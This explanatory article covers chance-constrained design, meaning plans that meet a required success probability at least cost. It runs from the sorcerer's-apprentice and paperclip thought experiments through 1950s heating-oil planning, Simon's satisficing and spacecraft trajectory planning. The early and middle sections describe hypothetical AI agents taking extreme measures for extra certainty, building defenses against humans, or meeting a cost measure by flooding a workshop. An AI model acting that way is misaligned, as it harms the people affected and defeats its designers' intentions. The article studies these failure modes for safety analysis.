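# Requiring a probability of success and minimizing cost: chance-constrained designs for planners and agents

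## What does it mean to fix a probability of success and minimize cost?

A chance-constrained design is a way of choosing a plan when nobody can guarantee the outcome. The designer first sets a required probability of success, say at least 95%, and then picks the plan that meets it at the lowest cost. The method comes from 1950s operations research, and control engineers and structural engineers use it routinely. More recently it has attracted people who worry about capable AI agents, because it seems to offer a way to stop an agent from taking extreme measures to gain the last fraction of a percent of certainty.

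The usual illustration of that worry comes from Disney's *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse, the sorcerer's apprentice, enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. The broom fills the cauldron, keeps pouring, and floods the workshop.

### Why the broom keeps pouring

Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, turns the cartoon into a decision problem. Suppose Mickey gives the broom a score of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 pm, and 0 otherwise. This goal looks modest because it concerns one cauldron and one morning, the score can never exceed 1, and a few trips to the well should be enough to earn it. Nate Soares used the same example in a 2017 talk at Google, which MIRI published as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. He points out that the broom doesn't get a point per bucket, which would have given it an obvious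 reason to overfill the cauldron.

The trouble starts once the broom is uncertain. It cannot choose an outcome directly. It can only choose a policy, meaning a rule that says what it will do in each situation it may meet, and it ranks policies by their expected score. Since the score is always 1 or 0, the expected score of a policy π is simply its probability of success:

E[score | π] = 1 × P(full | π) + 0 × P(not full | π) = P(full | π)

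So a broom that maximizes its expected score is maximizing its probability of success, whether or not Mickey thought of it that way.

Even when the cauldron looks full, the broom should not assign probability 1 to its being full. Statisticians call this Cromwell's rule, and it matters because a reasoner who gives a factual claim probability 1 can never change its mind, whatever it sees later. The broom's cameras may be faulty, or its memory of the last trip may be corrupt. Suppose it puts the probability at 99.9%. Another bucket would help in some of the remaining cases, for instance if the cauldron has a slow leak or if "full" means slightly higher than the broom assumed, so the trip might raise the probability to 99.91%. Nothing in the score counts against the trip, so the broom makes it. It then faces the same choice at 99.91% and decides the same way. Arbital describes the result as an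 infinite series of policies π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, each more laborious than the last and with a slightly higher expected score. The broom stops only when it reaches the limit of what it can do.

Besides doubt, the argument assumes that some available action reduces the doubt. If adding water did not raise the probability of success, or risked cracking the cauldron, the series of actions would end. For a weak agent, it ends early because the agent runs out of ideas. An agent with a great deal of knowledge and equipment has many more ways to slightly reduce its uncertainty, which is why people apply the argument to very capable systems and not to thermostats. The deadline makes pouring pointless after 1 pm but does not limit what the broom does before then.

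Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has a version with paperclips. In a passage quoted in John Danaher's summary of the book for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Bostrom claims that a sensible Bayesian agent told to make a million paperclips would never assign exactly zero probability to having failed. It would therefore keep making them, and might build an enormous computer to look for obscure ways it had miscounted. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page of online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an AI that must paint a car red. The AI spends its spare energy making extra sure that the car is red, and builds defenses so that nobody can repaint it. These are all thought experiments. They show what a decision rule implies for an agent that follows it exactly, but not how closely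 any real system follows it.

In his talk, Soares identifies two faults in the broom's instructions. First, the broom's score omits much of what Mickey's own score would include, such as −10 for a flooded workshop and −1,000,000 if someone gets killed. Second, the broom maximizes its expected score, so even a small omission has large effects. A chance-constrained design targets the maximizing, but it is harder to say whether it does anything about the omissions.

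### Four agents and one menu

Let p be the required probability, the lowest probability of success that the designer accepts. A success-constrained agent solves this problem:

minimize E[cost | π] over all policies π, subject to P(success | π) ≥ p

The condition on the right is a chance constraint, a condition that must hold with at least a stated probability. The failure allowance, 1 − p, is the highest probability of failure that the design permits. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024) writes this allowance as ε and states the same problem as finding the policy with the lowest expected cost among those whose probability of never reaching the goal is at most ε.

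A short list of plans helps show how this agent differs from similar ones. The plans can be read as ways to fill the cauldron, with E as the one that floods the workshop. Each plan's cost is in arbitrary units and is averaged over all possible outcomes.

| Plan | Probability of success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.80 | 1 |
| B | 0.90 | 2.6 |
| C | 0.95 | 3 |
| D | 0.99 | 10 |
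| E | 0.9999 | 1,000 |

**The success maximizer** chooses the plan with the highest probability of success, whatever the cost. It picks E, which costs 990 units more than D and raises the probability of success by less than one percentage point. If a plan F were added with probability 0.99999 and a cost of a million, it would switch to F.

Maximizing the probability of success first and using cost only to break ties is sometimes the right rule. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, a paper on planning when some failures are irreversible, give the example of climbing Everest. The climbers put no finite price on their own lives, so a planner should first maximize the chance of reaching the top without a lethal accident, and should consider expense only when choosing among the routes that tie for safest. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems*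 (2026) also puts the probability of meeting the goal ahead of cost. Otsubo objects that such orderings can produce overly conservative plans. The menu supports this objection, because no two of its plans have the same probability of success and so cost never affects the choice.

**The priced maximizer** puts a price on success and maximizes (price × probability of success) − cost. Kolobov and his coauthors also give an example of this. On the day of a concert in another city, someone remembers that they have an expensive ticket. A business jet would almost certainly get them there, at enormous expense. A regular airline is much cheaper but involves a connection they might miss. Since missing the concert costs them only the price of the ticket, they should take the airline.

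The paper phrases this as a penalty for failure, which the planner adds to its expenses and then minimizes. Setting aside a refinement that lets the planner give up when success would cost more than the penalty, the two versions are the same:

penalty × (1 − P) + cost = penalty − (penalty × P − cost)

The standalone penalty term is a constant, so minimizing the left side is equivalent to maximizing the bracket on the right. The bracket is the priced maximizer's objective, with the penalty as its price.

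Everything then depends on the price. At a price of 10 the agent takes plan A, for a net value of 7. At 100 it takes C, at 1,000 it takes D, and above 100,000 it takes E and behaves like the success maximizer. Kolobov and colleagues prove the general form of that last step: with a high enough penalty, the two kinds of planner agree. What the rule leaves to the designer is to say what success is worth in the units of cost. A concert ticket has a price printed on it. A full cauldron does not, and a designer who guesses too high gets the flood back. (A suitable price will often reproduce the choice that a required probability would have made, though not always.)

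**The threshold satisficer** accepts any policy whose probability of success is at least p, and has no rule for choosing among such policies. With p = 0.95, it may take C, D or E. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2014) describes the counterpart in computer science, which is the problem of deciding whether any strategy, whatever its cost, reaches the target with a probability above a given threshold.

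Arbital proposes this rule for the broom, with a threshold of 0.95, and calls the result "finally a taskish process (we think)". The rule ends the endless series, since extra work adds nothing once a policy passes. But flooding the workshop also passes, as the entry acknowledges, and so does filling the cauldron neatly and then destroying the world at five past one. In Danaher's summary, Bostrom similarly objects that nothing guarantees an AI would reach its 95% in a way that a human would find natural. Danaher says he does not know what to make of this, which is fair, because the rule permits E without implying that a satisficer will choose it. The plan a satisficer chooses depends on the order in which it searches, which the rule does not specify.

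**The success-constrained agent** closes this gap. With p = 0.95 it discards A and B, compares what is left on cost, and takes C.

Once the broom's plan reaches a 0.95 probability of success, adding another bucket raises both the probability and the cost. Under this rule, the extra probability has no value because the plan already meets the requirement, while the extra cost makes the plan worse. Among the policies in Arbital's series that meet the threshold, the order of preference therefore reverses, and the agent prefers the least laborious. The broom still cannot be certain that the cauldron is full, but this uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to act.

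This agent also requires someone to choose p, supply the probabilities, which in practice are estimates, and specify what happens when no plan is good enough. If p were 0.99999, for example, none of the available plans would qualify, and the rule as written would not select a plan.

*Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) applies this form to language models. It trains a policy that coordinates a small, cheap model and a large, accurate one to minimize expected cost subject to a user-specified level of reliability.

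### What the two halves leave out

"Success" may cover one condition or many. Suppose the broom has to make ten trips down a staircase without spilling. A single chance constraint applies to one condition, so the designer could require a probability of 0.95 for each trip separately. If the trips are independent, the probability that all ten succeed is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, which is probably lower than the designer intended. A joint chance constraint applies to all the conditions together. For all ten trips to succeed with probability 0.95, each trip needs a success probability of about 0.995. A designer who specifies only "95% safe" could mean either constraint, and the difference between them is large and grows with the length of the task.

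"Cost" is more ambiguous, because it can mean the recorded cost, which is what the agent's cost measure counts, or the intended cost, which is what the designer wanted it to count. The two can differ even in careful technical work. Otsubo defines his objective in two ways. One averages cost over only the runs that reach the goal, while the other also includes failed runs, up to the moment when success becomes impossible. Suppose a plan succeeds with probability 0.95, costing 2 when it works and 22 when it fails, with all of the 22 falling before that moment. Its cost is 3 if failures count and 2 if they do not. An agent that minimizes the cost of successful runs alone has no incentive to reduce the cost of its failures.

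The gap can be much wider with the broom. Mickey might measure cost by the number of buckets carried, which seems a reasonable proxy for effort and mess. A broom that diverts the nearest stream through the workshop carries no buckets and fills the cauldron with a probability well above 0.95, so its plan meets the requirement at zero recorded cost. The broom's original score left out the flood and the injuries in Soares's list, and this measure of cost leaves them out too.

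The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in MIRI's transcript of the talk, writes that a system optimizing an objective that depends on only some of the variables will often set the others to extreme values, and that the solution may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those others. His point holds for any objective, including a cost that an agent minimizes, though he was not writing about chance constraints.

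The success-constrained broom no longer tries to maximize its probability of success, but it still searches all the policies it can consider and picks the one that scores best on a measure someone specified. Does it now push cost to an extreme instead?

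## Where does the idea come from, and is it satisficing?

The first people to fix a probability of success and minimize cost were scheduling heating oil. Their problem was that in some winters no schedule could meet demand, not that someone might do the job too thoroughly.

### Heating oil and the weather

Charnes and Cooper, who were academics, and Symonds, who worked for Esso Standard Oil, studied heating oil planning for Standard Oil of New Jersey in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (1958). The company had to decide how much heating oil to make, at which refineries, and how much to store, without knowing how cold the winter would be. Storage space was limited, stocks had to stay above a minimum, and each decision about heating oil affected the refineries' other products.

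Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, recall that the model began as a game against nature. The planner picks a schedule and assumes that the weather will be whatever, within a permitted range, would hurt that schedule most. The best schedule is the one whose worst case is least bad. But the weather does not depend on a company's plans, and it seemed wrong to them to attribute "clairvoyant malevolence" to it.

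The company's policy of meeting all demand, which it held as the major supplier of a product of national importance, caused another difficulty. Some weather would create more demand than its resources could cover, and the modelers found that this had already happened several times. Relieving those shortages had required extraordinary measures outside the company's control.

No schedule could therefore meet demand in every possible winter. The modelers wanted to express a policy that would hold "almost all, but not all, the time", so they gave the weather a probability distribution and required the schedule to meet demand with at least a stated probability. They allowed for failure because certainty was out of reach. People who worry about the broom want the same allowance because the broom will keep trying for certainty even though it can't reach it.

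Charnes and Cooper's *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959) turned this into a general method for planning over time. They looked for decision rules, which are policies in the sense used for the broom. A refinery can use November's observed demand to set December's production, so the planner chooses a formula instead of a fixed schedule. The formula might be "make 40 units plus 0.6 times last month's demand", with the optimizer choosing the 40 and the 0.6. Their method first finds the best probability distributions, then approximates them as closely as possible with rules of a prescribed form.

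The prescribed form matters for the comparison with AI agents because a capable agent may search through plans that nobody listed. With a prescribed form, someone decides in advance which kinds of rule the optimizer may consider, so an optimizer that can only adjust two numbers in a production formula cannot divert a stream.

### Turning a chance constraint into an ordinary one

Planners already had simpler ways to deal with uncertainty. Madansky (1960), in *Use of the "expected value solution" in linear programming under uncertainty*, examines two: replacing each uncertain quantity with its average, or with a pessimistic estimate (the "fat" technique). Suppose demand for heating oil averages 100 units. A company that stocks 100 will run out in about half of all winters. If it stocks 160 it will be much safer, but it can't tell from the fat technique how much safer. With a chance constraint,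 the company first chooses the probability of meeting demand and then calculates how much to stock.

Let demand D follow a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and let x be the stock. The requirement is

P(D ≤ x) ≥ p

Subtracting the mean from both sides of D ≤ x and dividing by the standard deviation gives

Φ((x − 100) / 20) ≥ p

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. Now let z_p be the value for which that probability is exactly p. The requirement becomes

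x ≥ 100 + 20 z_p

This is an ordinary inequality with no probabilities to work out. Operations researchers call it the deterministic equivalent of the chance constraint. If each unit of stock costs money, the cheapest acceptable stock is 100 + 20 z_p.

| Required probability | z_p | Stock needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.645 | 132.9 |
| 0.99 | 2.326 | 146.5 |
| 0.999 | 3.090 | 161.8 |

The "fat" stock of 160 gives a probability of about 0.9987. No finite stock gives a probability of 1, because a normal distribution has no upper limit, so a company that maximized its probability of meeting this demand would keep adding barrels, as the broom keeps adding buckets. The extra barrels are fairly cheap, though. Moving from 0.95 to 0.99 takes 13.6 more barrels, and moving from 0.99 to 0.999 takes another 15.3, which are much smaller increases than the jump from 10 to 1,000 in the cauldron example.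 How steeply the cost rises near certainty depends on the problem.

Hillier (1966), in *Chance-Constrained Programming with 0-1 or Bounded Decision Variables*, gives the version needed when the plan itself affects the spread. Suppose a plan uses up a resource, and both the use and the supply are uncertain. The deterministic equivalent is then

mean of (use − supply) + z_p × standard deviation of (use − supply) ≤ 0

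Some figures that Hillier uses to test his approximations show the effect of the safety margin. They can be read as five yes-or-no projects that share a budget. Each project uses 10 units on average, with a variance of 10, and the budget averages 50, with a variance of 50. All these quantities are independent, and z_p is 2, which for a normal distribution means a required probability of about 0.977. On averages alone, the budget covers all five projects. With the safety margin, the left side of the constraint is 20 for five projects, about 9 for four and about −2 for three, so the budget covers only three.

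The multiplier z_p depends on the shape of the distribution. A planner who knows the mean and standard deviation but not the shape can use the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which replaces z_p with √(p / (1 − p)). In the heating-oil example, this raises the stock from 132.9 to 187.2 at p = 0.95, and from 161.8 to 732.1 at p = 0.999. Hillier warns that the bound allows for the worst possible distribution and will usually greatly overestimate the margin needed.

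He also assumes that choosing a plan does not change the probability distribution of the random quantities. That assumption is safe for a refinery, since its schedule does not affect the weather. But a scheduler that could influence its customers could also satisfy the constraint by making sure that fewer of them order oil.

### Three objectives, and the one called satisficing

The planner still needs an objective for choosing among the plans that satisfy the chance constraint. Charnes and Cooper (1963), in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, considered three:

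- The E model maximizes an expected value, such as average profit.
- The V model minimizes a variance, so that results stay close to their average.
- The P model maximizes the probability of reaching a target.

They proved that, for a general class of linear decision rules, each model has a deterministic equivalent that is a convex program, where any local optimum is also a global one. The letters refer only to the objective, and the same chance constraints can appear in all three models. Minimizing expected cost is the same as maximizing its negative, so the success-constrained agent solves an E model.

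Charnes and Cooper linked the P model to satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for choosing something good enough instead of the best. They offered the model as a way to study his idea alongside more traditional objectives.

Charnes and Kirby (1965), in *Some Special P-Models in Chance-Constrained Programming*, explain how the P model relates to satisficing. A person or firm regards some level of return as satisfactory and wants the best chance of reaching it. Suppose a long shot pays 1,000 with probability 0.2, a safer plan pays 120 with probability 0.95, and both otherwise pay nothing. An E model, which maximizes expected value, picks the long shot because its expected value is 200, against 114 for the safer plan. A P model, which maximizes the probability of reaching a target, picks the safer plan if the target is 100. Charnes and Kirby say that people and firms often prefer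 the safer kind of gamble, and that the P model was meant to help analyze this behavior.

They also point out that exceeding the target gains nothing in a P model. This is the feature that looks most like satisficing. Two rules with the same probability of reaching the target are equally good, even if one always earns more, so a P model will usually have many optimal solutions.

But Mickey's broom, which gets no credit for overfilling the cauldron, also solves a P model. Among the cauldron plans it picks E, the flood, unless another constraint rules that out, such as a budget of 10 units, in which case it picks D. The P model sets a fixed target for the amount of water but makes the probability of reaching it as high as possible. This may do no harm when a firm is choosing investments, because its other constraints keep the plans ordinary. But for an agent with many unusual ways to reduce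 its doubts, the objective that operations researchers associated with satisficing is the dangerous one.

P models were still associated with satisficing in the 1990s, when researchers applied them to data envelopment analysis. This method compares organizations that do similar work, such as schools, by how much they produce from what they use, and it had traditionally sorted them into efficient and inefficient. The researchers rewrote its models as P models, treating either the outputs alone or both inputs and outputs as random. They then modified these models to include Simon's idea, adding satisficing as a third category.

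### What Simon's satisficer does

Simon worked at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, as Cooper did. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he objects to the standard picture of a rational person, who evaluates every alternative and picks the best. He saw no evidence that people make such calculations in choices of any complexity. (The paper does not contain the word "satisfice", which CIO Wiki, a management reference site, dates to 1956.)

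Simon's replacement begins by simplifying the pay-offs. Someone selling a house might treat $15,000 as acceptable and anything below it as unsatisfactory. He calls this boundary the aspiration level. The chooser looks for a set of satisfactory outcomes, and then for an action whose possible outcomes all fall inside that set. When people examine alternatives one at a time, they take the first satisfactory one. A chess player who finds a forced mate plays it without checking whether another move also forces mate.

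Satisficing is meant to save effort. Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allows about 10²⁴ legal variations. In two positions he tried, searching for a good move instead of the best one cut the number he had to examine to fewer than 100.

The success-constrained agent does not save this effort. Simon explains the difference using linear programming, where testing whether a program is feasible is separate from finding the optimal one. If the planner only requires the pay-off to exceed some amount, that requirement becomes one more inequality, and any program that satisfies all the inequalities will do. The success-constrained agent also treats its required probability of success as a constraint, but it then looks for the lowest-cost program that satisfies all the constraints. It would reject Simon's first satisfactory alternative if another had a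 lower cost.

A nearer relative of the chance constraint appears in the draft that Simon (1953) wrote for the RAND Corporation under the same title. The draft lists three rules that he left out of the 1955 version in this form. One requires every possible pay-off of an action to reach a level k, and another requires the expected pay-off to reach k. The third, rule G, appears to accept an action if the total probability of pay-offs below k is no more than a small number ε:

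P(pay-off < k) ≤ ε

That is a chance constraint that allows a failure probability of at most ε, and it appeared five years before the heating-oil paper. It has no cost to minimize, so it describes the threshold satisficer.

| | Set in advance | Optimized | When the search ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon's 1955 rule | Aspiration level, which can change with experience | Nothing | At the first satisfactory alternative |
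| Simon's rule G | Pay-off level and failure allowance | Nothing | At any acceptable alternative |
| P model | Target level | Probability of reaching it | When no permitted plan is more likely to succeed |
| Success-constrained agent | Definition of success and required probability | Cost | When no acceptable plan is cheaper |

Simon's aspiration level also changes, whereas a required probability stays where the designer set it. He suggests what he calls a vague principle, that the level rises when people find satisfactory alternatives easily and falls when they don't. Lowering the threshold would help the success-constrained agent when no plan meets its requirement, because a plan would eventually qualify. Raising it is less desirable in a very capable agent, which would easily find satisfactory plans and so keep raising its standard. If the standard were a probability of success, the agent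 would drift back toward maximizing that probability.

Choosing by a threshold can even be a way of maximizing. In an appendix, Simon works out what acceptance price the house seller should set each day to maximize the expected sale price while taking the first offer that is good enough. The best price equals what the seller can expect to get if the house does not sell that day. If tomorrow is the last day and the seller expects $15,000 then, today's acceptance price should be $15,000. The calculation needs almost complete information about future offers, so Simon's ordinary seller starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in.

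In his later essay *From Substantive to Procedural Rationality*, Simon calls behavior substantively rational when it suits given goals within given constraints, and his first example is a problem of minimizing cost. The success-constrained agent fits that description, so it belongs with the optimizers Simon was arguing against.

Simon used "satisficing" more broadly in his Nobel lecture. In a passage quoted by CIO Wiki, he says that decision makers can satisfice by finding either an optimal solution for a simplified world or a satisfactory one for a more realistic world. The oil planners satisficed in the first sense, because they optimized for a world with a known distribution of demand and a limited set of rules. But the optimizer they ran on this simplified model still searched for the lowest cost.

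## How is the cheapest plan that meets the requirement found?

The heating-oil example had one condition, so one inequality was enough to find the cheapest stock. An aircraft has to satisfy many conditions throughout its flight, such as staying clear of a storm and a no-fly zone. Its passengers care about the probability of satisfying all of them, which calls for a joint chance constraint. This kind of constraint is much harder to compute with.

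### Why a whole mission is hard to compute

Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, call a requirement on the whole journey mission-wide, and a requirement on each single step stage-wise. They suggest that the mission-wide kind is more meaningful for some tasks, since small risks at each step can add up. (They avoid the term "joint chance constraint" because control engineers use it for both.)

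Multiplying the ten probabilities worked for the broom's ten trips down the staircase only because the trips were independent. The steps of a journey usually aren't independent. A gust that pushes an aircraft off course at one step leaves it off course at the next, so failures tend to come in runs. To get the exact probability of a safe journey, the planner has to integrate over all the paths the aircraft might take. If six numbers describe the aircraft's position and velocity at each of 15 steps, the integral has 90 variables, and an optimizer would have to compute it again for every plan it considers. The set of acceptable plans may also be non-convex, so an optimizer can get stuck on a plan that is cheaper than similar plans but not the cheapest overall.

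Boole's inequality offers a way around the integral. If F₁, F₂, …, Fₙ are the possible failures, then

P(F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₙ) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + … + P(Fₙ)

This holds however the failures are related. The planner can therefore give each condition its own risk bound δᵢ and make sure that the bounds add up to no more than the failure allowance:

δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ ≤ 1 − p

If each condition's probability of failure stays within its own bound δᵢ, the probability of any failure is at most 1 − p. Each bound is a chance constraint on a single condition, and for normally distributed errors it has the same kind of deterministic equivalent as the heating-oil constraint. The average path must stay at least z standard deviations inside the boundary, where a standard normal variable exceeds z with probability δᵢ.

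The drawback is that the sum counts overlapping failures more than once. For ten independent trips and an allowance of 0.05, equal shares limit each trip's probability of failure to 0.005. The exact limit is 0.0051, so the planner loses almost nothing. But if the broom's handle is loose and it spills either on every trip or on none, the same bounds hold the plan's probability of failure to 0.005, a tenth of what the designer was willing to accept, and the plan may cost more than it needs to.

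### Sharing out the failure allowance

Risk allocation means choosing how to divide the allowed probability of failure. Equal shares are the simplest choice, but they can be wasteful when a safety margin adds much more to the plan's cost in one place than in another.

Suppose a plan must satisfy two conditions, A and B, with a total allowed failure probability of 0.05. The error in each is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. A unit of margin costs 1 for A and 10 for B. Margin for A might mean setting off a little early, and margin for B a long detour around a storm. The total cost is the margin for A plus ten times the margin for B.

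| Share for A | Share for B | Margin for A | Margin for B | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.025 | 1.960 | 1.960 | 21.56 |
| 0.005 | 0.045 | 2.576 | 1.695 | 19.53 |
| 0.003 | 0.047 | 2.748 | 1.675 | 19.49 |
| 0.001 | 0.049 | 3.090 | 1.655 | 19.64 |

Every row meets the required probability of 0.95. Moving from equal shares to 0.005 for A and 0.045 for B adds about 0.62 to the cost of A's margin and cuts the cost of B's by about 2.65, a net saving of roughly 9%. The best split is close to 0.003 and 0.047. Reducing A's share further raises the total cost, because A's margin grows quickly as its share approaches zero and the added cost exceeds the saving on B.

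An optimizer can find the best split efficiently because each margin shrinks by less and less as its share grows. For shares below one half, this makes the problem convex if the rest of the problem is convex. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, use this property in a planner called p-Sulu. They assume that the failure allowance is at most 0.5, and remark that users of autonomous systems would not usually accept a higher risk.

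Their main example is a small automated aircraft that carries a passenger from Provincetown to Bedford, Massachusetts. It has to reach a scenic area within 30 time units, stay there for 5 to 10, and land within 60. The passenger accepts a 1% probability of failing to meet these requirements, but only a 0.0001% probability of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. The user also chooses what to minimize, such as fuel or flight time. Without a safety margin, the shortest route passes right beside the storm, and a small disturbance could push the aircraft into it. Ono and colleagues point out that this is typical, because an optimal plan is usually at the limit of at least one constraint.

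The planner solves the problem in layers. With a fixed schedule and no obstacles, it optimizes the route and the risk shares together. Obstacles add choices, such as whether the aircraft passes a storm on the left or on the right, and these can't be averaged because the average of the two routes goes through the storm. The planner searches over these choices using branch and bound, which discards a group of choices if even an optimistic estimate of its cost is worse than that of a plan already found. An outer search chooses the schedule in the same way.

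The resulting plans are near-optimal. Because the planner relies on Boole's inequality, its plans can still be safer than the user required, though by a smaller margin than with equal shares of the risk. An earlier sampling method by Blackmore avoids this by simulating many possible paths and counting the failures. It approaches the exact optimum as the number of samples grows, but it takes much more computation. Ono and colleagues tested p-Sulu in simulations of the aircraft and of an autonomous cargo spacecraft making a rendezvous.

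### Moving unused risk to where it helps

Ono and Williams had already published a simpler procedure in 2008, called iterative risk allocation. It leaves the optimizer as it is and adjusts the shares between runs. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2020), in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*, apply it to controllers that steer both a vehicle's average path and the spread of possible paths around it. Their version works as follows:

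1. Give every condition at every step an equal share of the failure allowance.
2. Find the cheapest plan for those shares.
3. Calculate how much risk this plan really takes on each condition. A condition is binding if the plan uses its whole share, and slack if it uses less.
4. Reduce each slack share part of the way toward the risk that the plan really takes.
5. Divide the freed allowance equally among the binding conditions, and go back to step 2.

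The procedure stops when the cost barely changes from one round to the next, or when either all the conditions bind or none do.

Suppose the aircraft's cheapest route runs close to a storm on its right and at least 4 units from a no-fly zone on its left. Position errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the allowance is again 0.05. With equal shares of 0.025, the aircraft must keep a margin of 1.96 units from the storm. At 4 units from the no-fly zone, the real risk is only about 0.00003, so almost all of that share is unused. If each round moves 30% of the unused part to the storm, the first round raises the storm's share by about 0.0075, to 0.0325, and the margin falls to 1.85. After the second round the margin is 1.78. With further rounds it approaches 1.645, the margin if the storm had the entire allowance.

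The cost never rises during this process, whatever the vehicle. When the procedure reduces the slack shares, it rules out some plans, but not the current one, which takes less risk than the new shares permit. Since the current plan was the cheapest before, it is still the cheapest of those that remain. When the procedure then increases the binding shares, it only adds plans, so the lowest cost cannot rise. The shares never add up to more than the allowance, so a designer who stops early still has a plan that meets the requirement.

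The procedure never raises the cost, but it may still stop above the minimum. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras, citing the 2008 paper, say that the allocation is optimal if all the conditions bind or if none do. For convex problems, this is right when none bind, because allowing more risk then can't lower the cost. But it is wrong for the example with margins costing 1 and 10, where both conditions bind from the start and the procedure has no unused risk to move. It stops at equal shares and a cost of 21.56, and a planner has to optimize the shares directly to reach 19.49.

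Pilipovsky and Tsiotras tested the procedure on a simulated docking. A 300 kg spacecraft approaches a target spacecraft in orbit at an altitude of 800 km, over 15 steps of four seconds each. The probability that it ever leaves a region visible from the target must be at most 0.03. The controller minimizes an expected cost that combines thrust with distance and speed relative to the target.

With equal shares of the risk, the plan's probability of failure was 0.0123, less than half the allowance. With iterative risk allocation it was 0.02998. Iterative risk allocation assigned most of the risk to the right and top boundaries of the region, because the spacecraft flies near them for most of the approach. Two methods that replan as they go, both using equal shares, had failure probabilities of 0.01128 and 0.00105.

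The figure of 0.02998 is surprisingly close to 0.03. A spacecraft that has left the region is probably still outside it four seconds later, so failures at neighboring steps should overlap, and the probability of at least one failure should be clearly lower than the sum of the individual risks. The paper defines its figure as the joint probability, but it may be that sum, in which case the actual probability of failure is lower.

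The cost fell only slightly. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras count the result as an improvement because the plan is less conservative and comes closer to the risk the designer specified. They are right by the rule that defines a success-constrained agent, under which any reduction in cost is an improvement as long as the plan stays within its allowed risk. But by their figures, the procedure more than doubled the probability of failure to achieve this small reduction, and a designer who had seen both plans might have preferred the first.

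### Working backward from the end

Dynamic programming is the standard exact method for planning over time. It starts at the last step and works out the best action in each possible state. It uses those results to find the best actions one step earlier, and continues back to the beginning. This produces a complete policy, but it works only if the best action in a state depends on that state alone.

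A mission-wide constraint violates this condition. Suppose that after its first step an agent is equally likely to be in an easy situation, where it is certain to succeed, or a hard one, where it succeeds with probability 0.9. Its overall probability of success is 0.95, which meets a requirement of 0.95. A planner that works backward and applies the requirement to each situation separately would reject the plan for the hard situation and choose a higher-cost one to get safety the designer never asked for. The acceptable risk in the hard situation depends on the risk the agent would have taken in the easy one, which its current state does not record.

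Wang and Gros express this in terms of a penalty that the planner adds to the cost and that depends on the probability of success. Ordinary dynamic programming works if averaging over situations before applying the penalty gives the same result as averaging afterward. Linear penalties, including the one used by the priced maximizer, have this property. A hard requirement does not, because its penalty is zero when the probability of success is at least p and infinite when it is lower.

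One solution is to add a function to the state, alongside the agent's position. For every possible position, this function gives the probability density of the agent being there without having failed so far. The policy determines how the function changes from step to step, and its integral over all safe positions at the end is the probability that the whole mission succeeds. The planner can therefore check the mission-wide requirement exactly, without Boole's inequality, and find the cheapest plan that meets it.

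This method makes the problem far larger, because a position might take three numbers to describe, while a function over all positions takes infinitely many. Wang and Gros illustrate the method on a problem with one dimension, two steps and an allowance of 0.1, and present it as a basis for future approximations. An earlier method, published by Ono, Kuwata and Balaram in 2012, is easier to use. It splits the constraint with Boole's inequality, adds a penalty for the resulting risks to the objective, and applies ordinary dynamic programming. The three, with a fourth coauthor, later applied it to robotic space exploration.

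Replanning adds another difficulty. Many controllers plan a short way ahead, carry out the first action, and plan again with new measurements. As of 2022, Wang and Gros knew of no controller of this kind that rigorously guaranteed a mission-wide constraint. A controller that allowed itself a new 0.05 probability of failure on each of twenty independent stretches of a journey, and used all of it each time, would have a probability of about 0.36 of completing the journey. A designer who wants 0.95 for the whole journey has to make the controller track how much of the allowed failure probability it has already used.

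### What current spacecraft designs do

Two papers from 2026 show what engineers now minimize and the probability of success they require. Both set that probability for each condition separately rather than for the whole mission.

*Convex Block-Cholesky Approach to Risk-Constrained Low-thrust Trajectory Design under Operational Uncertainty* (Oguri and Lantoine, 2026) plans a 1,700-day flight from Earth to the dwarf planet Ceres, with a flyby of Mars. The 3,000 kg spacecraft has a weak engine that fires for long periods. The cost is the total change in velocity the engine must supply, which largely determines how much propellant the mission needs. Nobody can know this total in advance because the spacecraft will correct its course along the way, so mission designers commonly minimize its 99% quantile, the amount that will be enough in 99% of cases. The paper minimizes an upper bound on that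 quantile, which is easier to compute.

The flyby must stay at least about 300 km above Mars, and the thrust must not exceed the engine's maximum. Each condition must hold with probability 0.999.

| | Planned altitude at Mars | Planned velocity change | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring uncertainty | 300 km | 6.74 km/s | not calculated |
| With chance constraints | 417 km | 6.81 km/s | 7.09 km/s |

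In the plan that ignores uncertainty, the spacecraft passes Mars at exactly the lowest permitted altitude, because a closer pass gives more help from Mars's gravity. If navigation errors were as likely to be downward as upward, the spacecraft would come in too low about half the time. Adding the chance constraint raises the planned flyby by 117 km and the planned velocity change by only about 1%. The optimizer also reduced thrust just before Mars and just before Ceres, leaving room for late corrections. Mission designers usually add such margins by hand, but here the optimizer produced them.

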